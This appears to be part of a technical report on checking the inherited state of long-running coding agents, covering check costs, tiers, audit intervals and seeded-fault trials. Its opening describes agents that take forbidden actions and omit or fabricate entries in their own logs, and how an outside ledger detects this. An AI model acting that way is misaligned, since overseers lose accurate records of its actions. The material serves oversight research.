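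Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves that no analysis of an agent's own log can establish that the agent did nothing forbidden. An agent that took a forbidden action and left it out of the log can produce the same log as one that did only what it logged, so any method that reads only the log has to give the same answer for both. In a constructed example, an agent's signed and chained log passes every check and lists three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway recorded four.

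A record can miss an event without dishonesty. In *Resume Means Resume*, two processes resumed the same paused LangGraph run at the same moment. Both carried out the action that was waiting for approval, in all ten repetitions on each of two databases. The saved state showed only one execution, and the duplicate appeared only in a separate record of the effects.

Finding omissions therefore takes a second record that the agent does not write, such as the log of a mail gateway, a payment provider or a code host. In *Hearsay* (2026), a process outside the harness records every request to the model and every reply. A program then compares this ledger with the harness's own log. An entry found only in the ledger was omitted from the log, and an entry found only in the log was invented or changed later. Zhao reports that chaining the harness's own log caught none of the 28 omissions and fabrications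 planted in the logs, and that the outside ledger caught all of them.

The comparison has to be automatic, because people or models who only read the ledger did no better at answering questions about the run. Most of what they cited was the agent's own words, and the ledger shows only that the agent produced them. In the search example, entry 41 likewise reliably shows that the agent made a claim about search in session 5, but the agent had to run a search in session 7 to learn that the claim was false.

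## What the checks cost and how often to run them

Searching for one archived note takes seconds, but an agent that ran every check described so far could spend hours before starting its own work. Even short checks add up. The project described in Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 per session. A five-minute check at the start of every session would have added almost 170 hours of agent time.

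### What a check costs

The most visible drawback of the checks is the time they take. Carlini found that agents can't tell how long something takes and will spend hours running tests if left alone. The project's test script therefore had a default `--fast` option that ran a random 1% or 10% of the tests. Each agent always ran the same sample, so it could identify regressions with certainty, and the different agents' samples together covered all the files.

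A check may also need a running environment. In the first version of its hosted agent service, Anthropic made every session wait for a container to start and copy the repository, even if the session never used either. Starting containers only when needed cut the median wait for the first token by about 60%. Requiring a smoke test at the start of every session would bring that wait back, even for a session that only answers a question about the code.

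Test output uses up tokens and context before the work begins. Carlini advises printing a few lines at most and writing the rest to a log file that the agent can search. Notes use few tokens by comparison. Those in the experiment by KC and Budathoki added less than 3,000 characters to the median first prompt and saved more tokens later than they added. Using more tokens does not reliably raise the success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* compared three harnesses on 50 tasks and found up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task, while success rates for the same model differed by at most eight percentage points.

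False alarms can be a bigger drawback than the work of running the checks. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested gates that check an agent's stored information before it acts. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, agents completed 35.5% of tasks with no checks and 11% when the gate checked everything. Checking everything reduced harmful runs from 19.5% to 8.5%, but the gate initially let through only 55% of safe actions.

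Tests can also change the system they examine. A sign-up test creates an account, and a test of reminders may email a real customer. Clean-up commands carry a similar risk. One of Carlini's agents accidentally ran `pkill -9 bash`, which killed its own session and the loop that would have started the next one. Carlini recommends running such loops in a container, which protects the machine. Emails sent from a container still reach their recipients, so the checks also need test accounts.

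### When a check pays for itself

A simple rule weighs these costs against the benefit. Let q be the chance that the inherited state is broken, d the chance that the check finds the fault, and D the extra cost of finding it later. Let f be the chance of a false alarm when nothing is broken, and a the cost of dealing with one. A check that costs c is worth running when:

c < q × d × D − (1 − q) × f × a

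Suppose that q is 0.1, d is 0.6, D is 90 minutes, f is 0.05 and a is 10 minutes. The check saves 5.4 minutes on average and loses 0.45 to false alarms, so it pays if it takes less than about five minutes. These values are assumptions, and changing them one at a time moves the limit a long way:

| Change | Most the check may cost |
|---|---|
| None | 5 minutes |
| The chance of a broken state doubles to 0.2 | 10.4 minutes |
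| The chance of a broken state falls to 0.02 | 0.6 minutes |
| The false-alarm rate rises to 0.32 | 2.5 minutes |
| An equally good, independent check has just passed | 1.9 minutes |
| An undetected error is irreversible and costs 40 hours | 2 hours 24 minutes |

The false-alarm rate of 0.32 comes from the earlier calculation for three browser tests. The limit for a second check is low because the chance of a broken state falls from 10% to 4.5% once the first check passes.

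D usually grows with delay. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) models a person who supervises an agent's steps. When the person finds an error, they return to the last verified state and check forward to the first mistake, and the agent redoes everything from there. If a project was last verified after session 4, went wrong in session 6, and the fault appeared after session 10, someone has to check sessions 5 and 6, and the agent has to redo sessions 6 through 10. That is close to a worst case, because features that don't depend on the mistake can usually be kept.

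A check is useful only if its result could change what the agent does next. An agent about to correct a spelling mistake in the manual does not need to test payments first. In an example from Wang and colleagues, an agent can use a delivery address saved 60 days ago without checking it when sending routine printed documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable. When they varied only the loss from a mistake, their gate checked 0% of low-loss cases, 15.8% of medium-loss cases and 62.8% of high-loss cases.

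An imperfect check may not be enough to justify an irreversible action. In the example, a 4.5% chance of a fault remains after the check passes. If the error would lose 40 hours, the expected loss from acting is still 107 minutes. Wang and colleagues prove that, with an imperfect check, the agent should not act even after a pass if the possible loss is above a certain level. In that case, the agent should skip the check and either decline or ask a person.

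The same reasoning applies to repairs after a failed check. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026) calculates the expected benefit of another repair round as (1 − b) × α − b × β, where b is the chance that the work is already correct, α the chance that a repair fixes faulty work, and β the chance that it breaks correct work. If α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, repairing helps as long as b is below 83%. With the original values, 43% of failed checks are false alarms, so a repair is worth attempting. If only 2% of inherited states are broken, 80% of failed checks are false alarms. A repair then barely helps, and rerunning the failed test first takes much less work.

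### Matching the check to the occasion

A project cannot estimate these values again for every session, but it can sort sessions into tiers based on events that make a fault more likely or a missed fault more harmful.

| Tier | When to run it | What it adds | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check | Every session | Notes against git and running processes, a restart and the core path | 5 minutes |
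| Broader check | After a crash, a change of model, a merge or a long gap, or when the quick check fails | Tests whose evidence has expired, and the state of outside services | 20 minutes in total |
| Full audit | Before a release or an irreversible action | Every requirement in the original request, the full test suite and a separate verifier | 90 minutes or more |

A crash can leave half-finished edits and payments that nobody recorded. A merge can combine two changes that work separately but fail together. During a long gap, passwords expire and colleagues change the project. After a change of model, the new model may follow the old one's mistakes, as strong models did when continuing from weaker models' transcripts in the experiment by Ganz and colleagues.

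If a merge raises the chance of a broken state to 30% and the broader check finds 80% of faults, the limit becomes about 21 minutes, which the table rounds to 20. A project with a log can replace these guesses with its own figures by counting the sessions that started from a broken state and measuring how long each fault found late took to repair.

### One resumption with a time budget

Suppose an agent resumes work on the note-taking program, which has 40 finished features with evidence records. The agent has to let users share notes by link, then release a version that deletes an old column from the live database.

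| Minutes | Check | Result | What would trigger the next tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Read the request, the notes and the last rejected work | Nothing unresolved | A rejection that nobody dealt with |
| 1–2 | Compare the branch, commit and running processes with the notes | A colleague has merged changes to 11 files | The merge, so the broader check will follow |
| 2–3 | Restart the server from the current commit | It starts | A server that does not start |
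| 3–5 | Create a note, search for it and reopen it | All three steps work | Two failures in a row |
| 5–8 | Compare the changed files with the evidence records | Six tests depend on them | No way to tell which tests the changes affect |
| 8–13 | Rerun the six tests | Five pass, but exporting archived notes fails | Failures in several unrelated features |
| 13–14 | Repeat the failed test and read the error | It fails in the same way | A cause the agent cannot explain |
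| 14–16 | Check the email service and its password | Both work | An outside action with an unknown outcome |

The loop in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) starts in a similar order. Each cycle first reads the previous cycle's rejection, then measures the actual state before relying on any summary.

The agent has used 16 of its 20 minutes. It repairs the export, reruns the six tests and starts on the new feature at minute 30. The quick check alone would have missed the fault because the core path does not include exporting. The agent ran the export test only because the merge had triggered the broader check.

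At minute 150 the new feature works, and the planned release triggers the full audit. The agent runs all 40 feature tests, which take 30 minutes at 45 seconds each. A separate verifier then spends 50 minutes testing the requirements in the original request. In the last ten minutes, the agent restores a backup to a separate machine and deletes the column there, to confirm that the backup is usable and that the program works without the column. Any failure blocks the release. If everything passes, the user must still approve the deletion, because a passing audit leaves some risk.

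### How often to run the full suite

There is little direct evidence on how often to run all the tests. *StateHarness* (Zou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that records an agent's findings, changes and unfinished work. The harness's closing instructions advise the agent to save the full test suite for the end and run it at most once. The harness does not enforce this, and in one case study the agent ran the suite twice.

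That case, a bug in the database tool sqlglot, shows why a strict limit could be harmful. The agent's first repair passed the target test but broke a test for another database system. The agent found this through further testing and narrowed the repair. The same model without StateHarness stopped after the target tests passed and left ten regressions. A second full run is reasonable if the agent changes shared code after the first.

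The overall results for such harnesses are mixed. Zou and colleagues compared StateHarness with plain Claude Code and with LongHorizon-Harness on 37 chains of related bugs, using Claude Sonnet 5 for all three. In LongHorizon-Harness, an auditor evaluates progress before the next stage begins.

| Harness | Bugs fixed | Regressions | Average time | Recorded tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 35.1% | 16 | 300 seconds | 24,900 |
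| StateHarness | 39.5% | 23 | 383 seconds | 35,300 |
| LongHorizon-Harness | 32.5% | 47 | 2,214 seconds | 208,000 |

The harness with the most elaborate auditing took seven times as long as plain Claude Code, fixed fewer bugs and broke more. But on a second benchmark, that harness scored 0.525, above Claude Code's 0.427 and below StateHarness's 0.576. The three systems differ in too many ways for these results to show how often to test. StateHarness also worked through each chain in one continuous session, so the results do not cover resuming from notes.

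Theory gives a more general answer. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, consider an agent that checks its work every k steps and discards everything since the last successful check if it finds an error. If each step goes wrong with probability ε and a check costs as much as c steps, the cheapest interval is:

k = ½ × (√(c² + 4c ÷ β) − c), where β = −ln(1 − ε)

When errors are rare and checks don't take too much work, the best interval between checks is close to √(c ÷ ε) steps, where c is the work per check, measured in steps, and ε is the error rate per step. A check that takes four times as much work should therefore run about half as often. Zhao and colleagues tested the formula on GPT-6 Astra with chains of 16 arithmetic steps, where 4.9% of steps went wrong. When a check took as much work as 1, 4 or 16 steps, the intervals that required the least total work,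 among those they tried, were 4, 8 and 16 steps respectively, as they had predicted.

If one session in ten breaks something and a full audit takes as much work as two sessions, the formula gives an interval of three or four sessions between audits. The formula assumes that the check is perfect and that a failure wipes out all the work since the last check. With git, an agent can usually repair one fault and keep the rest of the work, so a project can go longer between audits.

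If the time a check takes grows in proportion to the work done since the last one, checking after every step is most efficient, because waiting saves no time. Rerunning the tests for recently changed code roughly fits this description, so it belongs in every session. A full test suite takes the same time however little has changed.

### Removing checks as models improve

Anthropic argues that each part of a harness is based on an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, which can go out of date as models improve. For example, context resets became "dead weight" once Claude Opus 4.5 no longer rushed to finish as its context filled up.

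With Opus 4.6, Anthropic found its evaluator unnecessary for parts the model could build reliably alone but still useful for harder ones. Verification instructions written for earlier models can also become harmful. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists "over-verification" as a topic in its guidance on how Claude Opus 5 differs from earlier Opus models, so an instruction to check everything may reinforce a tendency the model already has.

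The evidence from 2026 does not support removing start-of-session checks altogether. Li and colleagues tested five agents on inherited work. Even the best of them, GPT-6-Sol, succeeded about half as often on DeepSWE when it inherited work as when it started clean.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating all checks alike. A context reset compensates for a model's behaviour, so a better model can make it unnecessary. Comparing the notes with git, however, gives the agent information it cannot get by reasoning, such as whether a colleague merged a change yesterday. A better model still has to make this comparison, though it may not need an instruction to do so.

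### Testing a check with seeded faults

Ordinary use is a poor guide to whether a check is still needed. With the values used earlier, a check finds a fault in 6% of sessions, so there is a 29% chance that it finds nothing in 20 sessions. A developer can get an answer sooner by planting known faults:

1. Save a working copy of the project, including its database and running services.
2. Make several copies and plant one fault in each, such as a broken feature marked as passing, an outdated note, a missing requirement or a server running old code. Leave some copies unchanged.
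3. Start sessions from each copy with the same model, request and budget, half with the check and half without.
4. Record whether the agent finds the fault before it starts new work, whether the finished project passes hidden tests, and how much time and how many tokens it uses.
5. Use the unchanged copies to count false alarms.

Wang and colleagues used a similar design to test their gate. They saved a simulated environment after an agent had stored information about it, then applied a hidden change from one of ten families. The families included changes that mattered, changes that did not, and no change. Every run started from a saved state, so they could test different gates on identical situations.

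The faults the developer plants should resemble those that earlier sessions left behind. Almost any check would catch a syntax error that stops the program from starting, so planting one would make even a weak check look good. The failed submissions collected by Li and colleagues are a source of realistic faults. The git history must not reveal what the developer planted.

The comparison gives the value of d for the cost rule, which is the improvement over what the agent would find anyway. Suppose agents find 60% of the faults with the check and 50% without it. Then d is 0.1 instead of 0.6, and the longest the check may take falls from five minutes to less than 30 seconds. If the check takes five minutes, the developer can remove it from ordinary sessions and keep it for releases.

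A trial with 40 runs in each group is too small to measure a ten-point difference, because the uncertainty is about 22 points either way. With 400 runs in each group, the uncertainty is still about seven points. A developer with a small budget can look for large effects first and, when the result is unclear, keep the checks that take little time and compute.

Developers should also remove only one check at a time. When Anthropic first simplified its harness, it cut many parts at once, could not match the original's performance and could not tell which parts had mattered. Two checks may also detect the same fault. If the smoke test and the comparison with git both reveal a failed merge, developers can remove either one and still detect the failure, but not both. They should rerun the trial with the remaining checks after each removal, and again whenever the model changes.
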